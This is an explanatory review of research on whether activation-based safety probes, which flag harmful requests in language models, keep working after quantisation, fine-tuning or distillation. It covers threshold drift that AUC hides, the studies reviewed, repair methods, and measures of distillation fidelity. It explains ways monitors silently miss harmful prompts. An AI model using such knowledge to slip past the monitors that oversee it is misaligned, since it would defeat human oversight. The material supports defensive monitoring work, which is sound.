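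Xu and colleagues came closest to targeted erasure with a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after relearning. In a second run, it fell to 27.8% and recovered to 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", but neither run used the relearning data from the table above. The first used other data of the same kind, and the second used unrelated data. In the first run, the average drift after unlearning was 11.8, hardly more than the 11.5 for gradient ascent at the low learning rate, where relearning on the forget set restored everything. The lasting loss may therefore be due as much to the weaker test as to the better method. These results suggest that ordinary further training is unlikely to bring the knowledge back by accident, but someone who still has part of the deleted data might recover it.

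## Reusing a safety probe after the model is updated

A developer who has trained a probe to detect harmful requests usually wants to keep it when the model changes, to avoid choosing a layer, training a new probe and validating it for every release. But a probe that no longer suits the model still produces a score for every prompt, and some scores still exceed the alarm threshold, so the developer may not notice the problem. The developer has to test the old probe on the new model, and the most common test doesn't detect a kind of change that updates often cause.

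### Movement along the probe's direction

A linear probe gives an activation vector x the score w·x + b, where w is the probe's weight vector and b is a constant. If an update changes the activation for a prompt from x to x + d, the score changes by w·d. When d is perpendicular to w, the score stays the same, however long d is. When d points in the same direction as w, the score increases by the length of d times the length of w.

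The monitor in the four-prompt example uses only the second coordinate. Adding 50 to the first coordinate of every prompt would not change its scores, but adding 2 to the second would stop it from flagging any of them. A tool that measures the distance between old and new activations would rate the harmless change as 25 times larger.

In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the directions perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w span 4,095 dimensions, so most of what an update does has little effect on the probe's score. A random direction has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012 with w. The size of the change in activations is therefore weak evidence of whether the probe still works.

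### What AUC ignores

Researchers usually test an old probe by its AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. A deployed monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold, so either change can alter which prompts it flags.

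Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow the same distribution with mean 2. The AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of benign prompts exceed. An update then raises every score by 1.3. A benign prompt now triggers an alarm if its old score was above 1.03, so the share of false alarms is

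1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.3) = 0.15.

| Change to every score | False alarms | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Raised by 1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Lowered by 1.3 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 6% | 67% | 0.92 |

Lowering the scores is the most dangerous of these changes, because the monitor then misses 95% of harmful prompts and the developer sees fewer complaints about false alarms. An auditor who looked only at AUC would rate all four rows the same.

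Such shifts multiply false alarms more when the threshold is stricter. With a threshold that 5% of benign prompts originally exceed, raising every score by 1.3 increases the false-alarm rate to 37%, which is about seven times the target rather than fifteen times.

A fixed threshold misses other changes, such as a reordering of prompts that all stay on the same side of it. AUC would detect this reordering.

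### Large drops after fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among similar-sounding safe ones. Duan trained five probes per task at each of six layers and applied them after up to twelve updates, which gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

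| Update | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits while loading | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights with GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations to 8 bits | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA, an adapter trained on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

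With any cut-off for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantised cases had large drops, compared with more than 35% of the fine-tuned ones. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the drops come from the weight change itself, not from the way the developer serves it.

The higher figure for QLoRA is harder to interpret because the LoRA rows pool adapters for general instructions, safety and privacy, while the only QLoRA adapter was for safety. Some of the difference could come from the training data.

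The share of probes with large drops varied widely by task: 57% for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for picking out unsafe requests among similar safe ones. Duan suggests that personal details may occupy low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. CKA gives such directions little weight, so it would be a poor way to identify which personal-information probes had failed.

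A developer with many probes can use predicted changes in AUC to decide which to check first. Duan trained a model to predict how much a probe's AUC would change, using information available before testing the update, such as the layer, the task and the original probe's margins. On kinds of update absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. It had little advantage on a language model absent from its training data, but this was a weak test because the study included only two language models.

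The information usually survived fine-tuning. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases where Duan tried this. The old probes' weight vectors no longer matched the direction that encoded the distinction, as with the rotated concepts in pretraining.

### How far a direction can turn

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether the angle between the old and new directions can show that a probe has failed. It used four base models, each with two successors: a chat model from the same developer and a model distilled by fine-tuning on reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1.

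The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests with similar wording. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model and tested it on types of prompts it had not been trained on. The safety direction is the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones.

| Base model and successor | Angle | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | New probe, successor |
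|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
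| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The last three columns give AUC. The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUC.

Simple geometry explains much of this. Suppose the two classes form round clouds with spread σ, and their centres lie a distance Dσ apart along the successor's safety direction. A probe at an angle θ to that direction still measures a spread of σ, but the distance between the centres shrinks to Dσ cos θ. Its AUC is therefore

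Φ(D cos θ / √2).

If a probe has an AUC of 0.93 when perfectly aligned, its AUC is still 0.90 when it is 30 degrees off and 0.77 when it is 60 degrees off.

Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation D and calculated what share of the successor's separation the old probe kept. For the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles between safety directions. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights. The probe's weight vector can differ from the safety direction, so the angle between two safety directions does not determine how much the probe loses. For the chat models, the probes kept more than predicted in two cases and less in two.

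The successors also separated the two classes better than their base models did, which hid part of the loss. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the old probe's AUC was 0.027 higher than on the base model but still 0.025 lower than a new probe's. An old probe can therefore keep the same AUC after an update and still be worse than a new one would be.

The angle depends on how the analyst scales the coordinates. The angles in the table come from activations divided by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate. Without this step, the cosine between the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor ranged from 0.63 (51 degrees) to 0.99 (8 degrees), depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out. A few coordinates with very large values dominate the raw cosine, so it mostly measures whether those coordinates changed. Using each model's own standard deviations instead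 of the base model's changed the scaled cosines by at most 0.013.

A turn of 30 to 35 degrees was also ordinary for these distilled models. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most turned about as much. An auditor who reported only the angle could make routine distillation look like targeted damage to safety.

A stable AUC also does not show that the probe detects harm itself. A probe that mostly responds to alarming words could keep the same AUC after any update that doesn't change how the model represents those words. On XSTest, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a classifier that used only the text. On prompts from OR-Bench, another set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, they scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher.

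The OR-Bench results also suggest that a probe's threshold may need to be reset after a model update, even if its AUC barely changes. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests on the base models. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled successors, although their AUC on this set changed by only −0.015 to +0.042.

### Stable ranking, unstable alarms

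Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect directly in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while replacing the model. They tested 16 updates between public models and repeated two of those tests on a second set of prompts, which gave 18 comparisons. The table shows six of these comparisons.

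| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 0.78 | 83% → 78% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
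| OLMo 2 7B, final training stage | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the largest case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by 0.0058, the largest AUC change in either direction among the comparisons. The ratio in the table is 17.4 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts. The rise in false alarms is close to the calculation above, where a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raised false alarms to 15% and detection from 37% to 83%.

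False alarms at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, the update of Mistral's chat model from v0.1 to v0.2. In that case, the probe's detection rate also halved, though its AUC stayed at 0.97. The update also changed two settings for handling long texts, so the new weights may not be the only cause. One case is too few to estimate how often updates make a monitor more permissive.

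CKA did not reveal the problem either. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet false alarms tripled. CKA is unaffected by mean shifts, which were the main cause of the failures. When Shire and Kim re-estimated the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the new model, the false-alarm rate returned close to its target in most cases. Re-estimating only the means gave about three quarters of that improvement.

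To test this explanation on the scores themselves, they took the benign scores from before each update and changed only their mean μ and standard deviation σ to the values after it:

new score = μ_after + (old score − μ_before) × σ_after/σ_before.

In 57 of 63 comparisons across several layers, these artificial scores matched the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5. Changing only the mean did so in 46. Most updates therefore changed the benign scores mainly by shifting and stretching them. When harmful scores move in much the same way, AUC hardly changes.

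Controlled fine-tunes show that little of the movement affects a probe. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, they measured the average shift of benign prompts in units of each coordinate's standard deviation.

| Training data | Length of the shift | Cosine with the probe | Shift along the probe |
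|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 |

For the safety adapter, 99.8% of the squared length of the shift was perpendicular to the probe's weights. But the part parallel to the weights was about 50 times as long as for the general adapter. Averaged over layers, the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of about 10 with the safety adapter and 1.6 with the general one. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. If so, training meant to make a model safer can disrupt its safety probe more than ordinary training does.

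Counting how many stored benign prompts now score above the old threshold detects most of these failures without new labels. In 156 comparisons across layers, this check flagged 94% of the large changes, where false alarms had at least doubled or halved, and correctly left 89% of the other cases unflagged. A rule based on Duan's two criteria, a drop in AUC of 0.05 or a final AUC below 0.70, flagged 2% of the large changes.

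### Why the results differ

Duan found that fine-tuning often ruins a probe, while Tsatsos found that probes still work after distillation. Shire and Kim found that a probe's ranking holds up but its threshold fails. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Quantisation and adapters for chat models | Distilled and chat successors of base models | Released successors and training stages |
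| Activations used | Last token of the prompt | Average of the last 8 tokens | Average of the whole prompt or the user's message |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Plain text | Plain text in nine comparisons, mostly chat templates in the other nine |
| Layer | Six fixed layers | Best layer before the update | Best layer before the update |
| Criterion | AUC falls by 0.05 or more | Change in AUC | False alarms at a fixed threshold |

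The criterion explains why Tsatsos's results differ from Shire and Kim's. None of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons would count as a failure under Duan's rules, and the false alarms on OR-Bench suggest that Tsatsos's probes had threshold problems too. But the criterion doesn't explain why Duan found so many large drops in AUC.

Token position may explain some of those drops. Shire and Kim repeated nine comparisons using only the last position in the chat template. When OLMo 2 7B went from a base model to its first chat version, AUC fell by 0.048 at the last position but rose by 0.003 when they averaged over the user's message. False alarms rose almost sixfold with averaging but fell by about half at the last position. The template's last position comes just before the model's reply, so training that changes replies probably affects it most. Shire and Kim also chose the layer and the probe's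 settings again for the last position, so token position may not account for all of the difference.

Prompt format can change along with the model. For OLMo 2, the base model received plain text and the chat version received text in its chat template. Two other updates changed the default system text that precedes the user's message. Changes to the model and to the prompt format both affect the activations that a probe reads, so the developer has to test the model with the exact format that users will encounter.

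The choice of layer also matters. Duan counted every probe at six fixed layers, while the other two studies reported the layer that had worked best before the update. Shire and Kim found drops in AUC of up to 0.106 at other layers.

The task also contributes. Nearly half of Duan's large drops came from the probes for personal information, which neither of the other studies tested. The most stable of Duan's four tasks used XSTest, the source of Tsatsos's prompts.

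Bakker and Louizos (2026), however, found larger drops in AUC than Duan did. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, they also trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Average AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.10, whereas at most 12% of Duan's fine-tuned cases on the same prompts had drops of 0.05 or more. The two studies used the same layers and had one model in common, so the fine-tuning data may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

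### Equal outputs do not protect a probe

Duan suggests that probes survive quantisation because quantisation aims to keep the model's outputs the same. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a result that shows why this is not enough. Let h(x) be the final hidden vector for input x, with d coordinates, and let the output matrix Λ turn it into a score for each token. Suppose a second model with vectors h′(x) and matrix Λ′ gives exactly the same scores:

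Λ′h′(x) = Λh(x) for every x.

If the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions and both matrices have rank d, then h′(x) = Mh(x) for exactly one invertible matrix M. If the output layer has a constant for each token, the two sets of vectors can also differ by a mean shift.

For a linear probe to give the same scores on the second model, its weights must change from w to (Mᵀ)⁻¹w. Equal outputs guarantee that a suitable linear probe exists, but the old probe may not work.

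The proof covers only the vector that the output matrix multiplies, after the last normalisation. Lee and Kondor note that earlier layers may have other symmetries. Duan's reassuring figures for quantisation do not extend to QuaRot, which rotates the residual stream, so the probe would have to be rotated too.

### Choosing a repair

The repairs differ in the data they need and the changes they can undo.

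| Repair | Data needed | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Benign prompts | A common shift or stretch of the benign scores |
| Re-estimate means and standard deviations | Benign and harmful prompts in the original proportions | A shift or stretch of each coordinate |
| Realign the activations | The same prompts in both models, without labels | A rotation or other linear change, depending on the map |
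| Use coordinates relative to anchors | A probe trained on such coordinates before the update | Depends on which model encodes the anchors |
| Retrain the probe | Labelled prompts | Any invertible linear change |

#### Resetting the threshold

The repair that takes the least work is to run stored benign prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine comparisons they repaired. The prompts must come from the same population as those that set the original threshold.

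Choosing a new threshold fixes the false-alarm rate but not how the probe ranks prompts. For the Mistral update that raised false alarms to 15%, detection was 40% before the update. After the update, it was 79% with the old threshold and 35% with the new one. The apparent gain in detection came entirely from flagging more prompts of every kind.

Re-estimating each coordinate's mean and standard deviation is riskier. The original probe subtracts an average taken over equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. If a developer re-estimates that average from live traffic, which is mostly benign, benign prompts end up where the midpoint between the two classes should be. In the normal example, the midpoint is 1, so this mistake adds 1 to every score and raises the false-alarm rate to 9%. On traffic with 1% harmful prompts, Shire and Kim measured false-alarm rates 5 to 10 times the target on one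 dataset and more than 20 times the target on another. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times the target.

Another shortcut is to set the threshold so that the monitor keeps flagging the same share of live traffic. This works only while the share of harmful prompts also stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, this method set the threshold too high, and the monitor detected only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

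#### Realigning the activations

Realignment fits a map from the new model's activations to the old model's on the same prompts, then applies the old probe to the result. Duan tried this on 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair. All 111 met a lenient standard for success, which required recovering at least half of the lost AUC or exceeding 0.70. Typical results were much better than that. AUC for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the correspondence between the two models was essential.

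A realigned probe can still have the wrong threshold. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map in 27 settings each, including their own fine-tunes. With ridge regression, which fits a general linear map with a penalty on large weights, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 settings. With Procrustes alignment of the centred activations, it was off by that much in 13. Both methods minimise the average error over all prompts, and the top 1% of benign scores, where the threshold sits, has little influence on that average. A developer who realigns a probe therefore needs to reset its threshold afterwards.

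Lee and Kondor argue for aligning only the part of the activations that the probes use. They stack the weight vectors of several probes into a matrix W. Any direction that W maps to zero doesn't affect any probe's output, so transferring the probes only requires matching the remaining directions. With eleven probes, this means matching eleven dimensions instead of thousands. When they transferred probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B this way, without labels, AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for toxicity and from 0.97 to 0.67 for jailbreaks.

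Lee and Kondor see a further advantage in that the restricted map fails on concepts outside the original set, while a full map hides the lack of coverage. For privacy violations, which the set did not include, only 1.4% of the probe's direction lay within the matched dimensions. On Qwen2.5-3B, AUC was 0.68 with the restricted map and 0.95 with the full one. The full map therefore worked, although there was no way to know this without labels. Lee and Kondor call such cases "silent failures", which is misleading for monitors that rank harmful prompts well. For a developer who wants to keep a particular probe and can test it, the full map is usually the better choice.

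#### Coordinates relative to anchors

Bakker and Louizos choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by the angles between its activation vector and those of the anchors, instead of by the model's own coordinates. With k anchors, each text has k coordinates, whatever the width of the model. A probe trained on these coordinates can run on any model that has processed the same anchors.

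If the new model encodes both the text and the anchors, rotating or uniformly scaling its vectors doesn't change these coordinates, but shifting their mean does. The same is true of cosine distances. In their test of model updates, however, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchor vectors from the old model. A rotation then moves only the new model's text vector, which changes its angles to the anchors and therefore its coordinates.

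The table gives the range of changes in AUC after the refusal fine-tunes.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | −0.098 to −0.080 | −0.081 to −0.048 |
| Relative to old anchors, one layer | −0.074 to −0.040 | −0.130 to −0.065 |
| Relative to old anchors, six layers joined | −0.042 to −0.033 | −0.012 to −0.001 |
| Relative to new anchors, six layers joined | −0.065 to −0.032 | −0.015 to −0.002 |

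Anchors helped clearly only when the vectors joined activations from six layers. With one layer, anchors made the larger model's probes less stable. Re-encoding the anchors with the new model, which restores the invariance to rotation, did not reliably help the six-layer probes. The benefit may therefore come mainly from combining layers. An ordinary probe on the same six layers would test this, but the ordinary probes in the comparison each used only one layer.

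Relative coordinates are more useful between models with different architectures, where an old probe cannot run, but they can fail there even when the new model encodes the information. Probes that predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct had an AUC of 0.52 when Bakker and Louizos moved them to GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached 0.79.

#### Retraining

Retraining a probe is often less work than it seems. Whether a prompt asks for something harmful doesn't depend on the model, so a developer who has kept the original labelled prompts can run them through the new model and fit the probe again. In Tsatsos's test, new probes trained on the same prompts as the old ones had an AUC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old probes on the same successors. A retrained probe also needs a new threshold.

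The old labels no longer suffice if the probe predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether the model is about to give a false answer. An update can change which prompts lead to that behaviour, so the developer has to collect and label new responses. Testing whether the old probe still works also requires these new labels, because an AUC calculated from the old model's behaviour would measure agreement with labels that may no longer be correct.

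## Judging whether a distilled model is faithful to its teacher

A distilled student is usually narrower than its teacher and often has fewer layers, so a developer cannot compare the two coordinate by coordinate or run the teacher's probes on the student. The developer first has to decide what kind of agreement counts as fidelity. Four kinds are common, and a student can have one without the others.

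| Kind of fidelity | Usual measure | What the measure ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Share of prompts with the same top answer | Any change in probability that leaves the top answer in place |
| Same probabilities | KL divergence | Most changes to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher |
| Same internal geometry | CKA or Procrustes similarity | Rotation, uniform scaling and mean shift, and with CKA most changes in low-variance directions |
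| Same readable concepts | Accuracy of a newly trained linear probe | Every invertible linear map, and whether the student uses the concept |

If a teacher refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and its student refuses it 51% of the time, refusal is the most likely response from both. But someone who sends the request twice has a 74% chance of getting the student to comply at least once, compared with 2% for the teacher.

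Comparing probabilities would reveal this difference. If p is the teacher's distribution over the next token and q is the student's, the KL divergence is

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. Each token counts in proportion to its probability under the teacher, so KL is lenient about rare tokens. Suppose the teacher starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 10,000 times. With a KL of 0.001 at that position, the student could do so once in 735 times, almost 14 times as often. Averaging over prompts can hide larger changes. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger phrase, the KL on those prompts can be 10 while the average is only 0.001.

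### Equal probabilities fix the last layer up to a linear map

Lee and Kondor's proof about identical token scores, which explained why a frozen probe can fail, has a counterpart for probabilities. It belongs to a family of results known as linear identifiability. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, state it for any model whose last step has the form

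p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here f(x) is the final hidden vector for input x, with m coordinates, g(y) is the output vector for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Comparing each token with a fixed reference token y₀ removes the denominator:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Choose m tokens and put their differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

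f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

The matrix in front of f′(x) is the same for every input, so the two models' final vectors differ only by a linear map.

The last step requires L to be invertible, which is why the theorem needs a diversity condition. The final vectors f(x) must span all m dimensions, and so must the differences g(y) − g(y₀). A classifier with two coordinates and only two possible answers fails this condition because it has a single difference, which fixes only one combination of the coordinates. The other combination has no effect on the output, so a student with identical outputs could have lost whatever the teacher stored there. Language models can meet the condition because their vocabularies are much larger than their width. The theorem does not cover earlier layers.

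A narrower student cannot meet the theorem's other requirement, exactly equal probabilities. Under the diversity condition, the teacher's log-ratios for all inputs and tokens form a matrix of rank m, and a student with fewer than m coordinates can only produce a matrix of lower rank. The largest Apertus student, for example, has 3,072 coordinates, so it could not exactly reproduce the probabilities of a 4,096-coordinate teacher that meets the condition. Judging a distilled model therefore requires knowing whether nearly equal probabilities lead to nearly equal representations.

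### How little a small KL guarantees

A small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee that their final vectors are similar. Nielsen and three co-authors constructed pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL, yet no invertible linear map could bring their final vectors close together. The models in each pair differ on very unlikely tokens, which hardly affect KL but still constrain the final vectors.

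Nielsen and colleagues therefore study a distance that gives every token equal weight. A token's logit is f(x)·g(y). Let u(x) be the list of a model's logits after subtracting their average, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The squared logit distance is

d² = mean of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²,

where the mean is over inputs.

Suppose there are only two tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.99999 and 0.00001. The student gives the second token 0.00000001. The KL is only 0.00006, but the log of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities has changed by 6.9, and d² is 24.

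Nielsen and colleagues prove that the two measures limit each other:

2 KL ≤ d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) KL,

where τ is a lower limit on the probability that either model gives to any token, and must be below 1/3. The left-hand inequality means that a small logit distance always implies a small KL. The right-hand one is much weaker. If τ is 0.00001, then (log τ)² is 132.5 and the factor is 53 million. A KL of 0.001, which looks like close agreement, therefore limits d² only to about 53,000.

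With 100 possible answers, that limit is useless. No log-probability can differ by more than 11.5 between two such models, so d² is at most about 13,000 whatever the KL is. The limit guarantees a d² of at most 1 only when the KL is below 0.00000002. It is even less useful for language models, because some token in a vocabulary of 128,000 must have a probability of 0.000008 or less. Nielsen and colleagues also show that a better proof could not remove most of the dependence on τ.

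A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. The mean CCA between the two models' final vectors is at least

1 − d²/(mμ),

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the m directions they occupy. With 4,096 coordinates and μ = 0.01, a d² of 4 guarantees a mean CCA of 0.90.

A similar guarantee holds for concepts. If a linear probe can read a concept from the teacher's final vectors, the best new probe on the student matches the teacher probe's probabilities to within a KL of ½‖A‖²d², where the matrix A expresses the teacher probe's weights as combinations of the token vectors g(y). If a concept has little effect on any token's logit, A has to be large, so the guarantee is weakest for concepts that the teacher represents but rarely expresses. These may include the ones a safety team most wants to monitor.

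### Concepts lost in distillation

Nielsen and colleagues tested the consequences on SUB, a set of artificial bird images. Each image belongs to one of 33 classes and shows one of 33 attributes, such as a crest of a certain colour. They trained a teacher so that a linear readout of its ten final coordinates could identify both an image's class and its attribute. They then trained students with the same architecture to match the teacher's output distribution, using either KL divergence or one of two versions of the logit distance.

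| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a new probe for attributes | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL student classified the birds slightly better than its teacher, but a new probe could barely read the attributes from it (guessing gives 0.03). A developer who checked only the answers would have called this student faithful. The other two students had a mean CCA of 0.99 but lost at least 17 percentage points of attribute accuracy, so mean CCA overstates their fidelity.

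The students trained on logits also ended with a lower KL than the student trained on KL, so the experiment does not compare students that match the teacher's probabilities equally well. Some of the gap may come from KL being harder to optimise here. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the gap was smaller, with a mean CCA of 0.52 for KL and about 0.77 for the logit distances.

Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models. In a language model, the logits of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens may be mostly noise that a student should ignore. But common shortcuts in language-model distillation discard even more information than KL does. The Apertus students learned from the teacher's 256 most likely tokens at each position, which give 255 probability ratios, far too few to determine a final vector with thousands of coordinates.

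### Matching geometry during training

Developers who can see the teacher's activations can train the student to match those too. Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, compare CKA, Procrustes distance, and the error of a learned linear map from the student's activations to the teacher's as losses for this training. They define a student's geometry as correct if the inner product between the activations for every pair of inputs is the same as in the teacher.

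By that standard, a perfect CKA is not enough. For example, a student's activations could be the teacher's unit-length activations scaled by √(1 − ε), plus the same component √ε in a new direction for every input. A cosine of c between two inputs then becomes (1 − ε)c + ε, so with ε = 0.5, activations that pointed in opposite directions become perpendicular. With the usual centring, CKA is still exactly 1, because the change is only a uniform scaling and a mean shift. Bhattarai and colleagues regard this as a defect of CKA. For a developer, it is a defect if something downstream depends on the mean, as a monitor with a fixed threshold does.

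They also prove that a learned map with zero error preserves geometry only if the map itself preserves lengths and angles. Zero error would still be the best result for reusing probes. If the student's activations times a matrix P equal the teacher's, then a probe with weights Pw on the student gives the same scores as a probe with weights w on the teacher. Real students never reach zero error, and directions with little variance contribute little to the remaining error.

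Procrustes distance is zero exactly when all the inner products match. It also gives low-variance directions more weight than CKA does, so training a student to minimize it should do more to preserve them. In tests on BERT and on OPT, a family of text-generating models, losses based on Procrustes distance or inner products raised students' scores on classification and instruction-following tasks by up to two percentage points. These scores do not show whether the students kept any particular concept.

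Low-precision models show more clearly how similarity in outputs can differ from similarity in geometry. In *Beyond Output Matching*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rounded two language models to four bits, then trained the rounded versions to match the originals, first with KL alone and then with KL plus a CKA term for each layer. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and CKA with the original model at the last layer.

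| Version | Nemotron 3 Nano, accuracy | Nemotron, CKA | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.1% | 1.000 | 79.6% | 1.00 |
| Rounded only | 85.0% | 0.983 | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Rounded, trained on KL | 87.9% | 0.740 | 68.5% | 0.86 |
| Rounded, trained on KL and CKA | 88.3% | 0.985 | 72.3% | 0.97 |

Training on KL recovered much of the lost accuracy on Nemotron but moved the last layer further from the original. An auditor who used CKA to choose between this version and the one that had only been rounded would have picked the less accurate one.

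Tu and colleagues argue that preserving geometry helps the model reason, because adding the CKA term improved both columns. The evidence is moderate. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Nemotron's 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance, although the Qwen model also improved on science and programming questions. The fall in CKA to 0.74 is hard to interpret, since a few outlying inputs can lower CKA sharply without any loss of information. Tu and colleagues did not test whether probes still worked.

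If a developer trains a student to raise its CKA with the teacher, a high CKA is no longer independent evidence of fidelity. Even without such training, much of the similarity may predate distillation. *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong et al., 2026) found that CKA between a student and teachers from the same model family was already high in most layers before distillation began. With teachers from other families, CKA was much lower in the middle layers. A developer should therefore report how much CKA changed during distillation as well as its final value.

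*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) gives an example of a more independent check. The task was entity tracking, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then recalls the contents of one box. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that do this in Llama models. Wadhwa and colleagues paired heads in a 1-billion-parameter student with heads in an 8-billion-parameter teacher when removing them had similar effects on accuracy. They then trained only the student's paired heads, with or without a CKA term for each pair.

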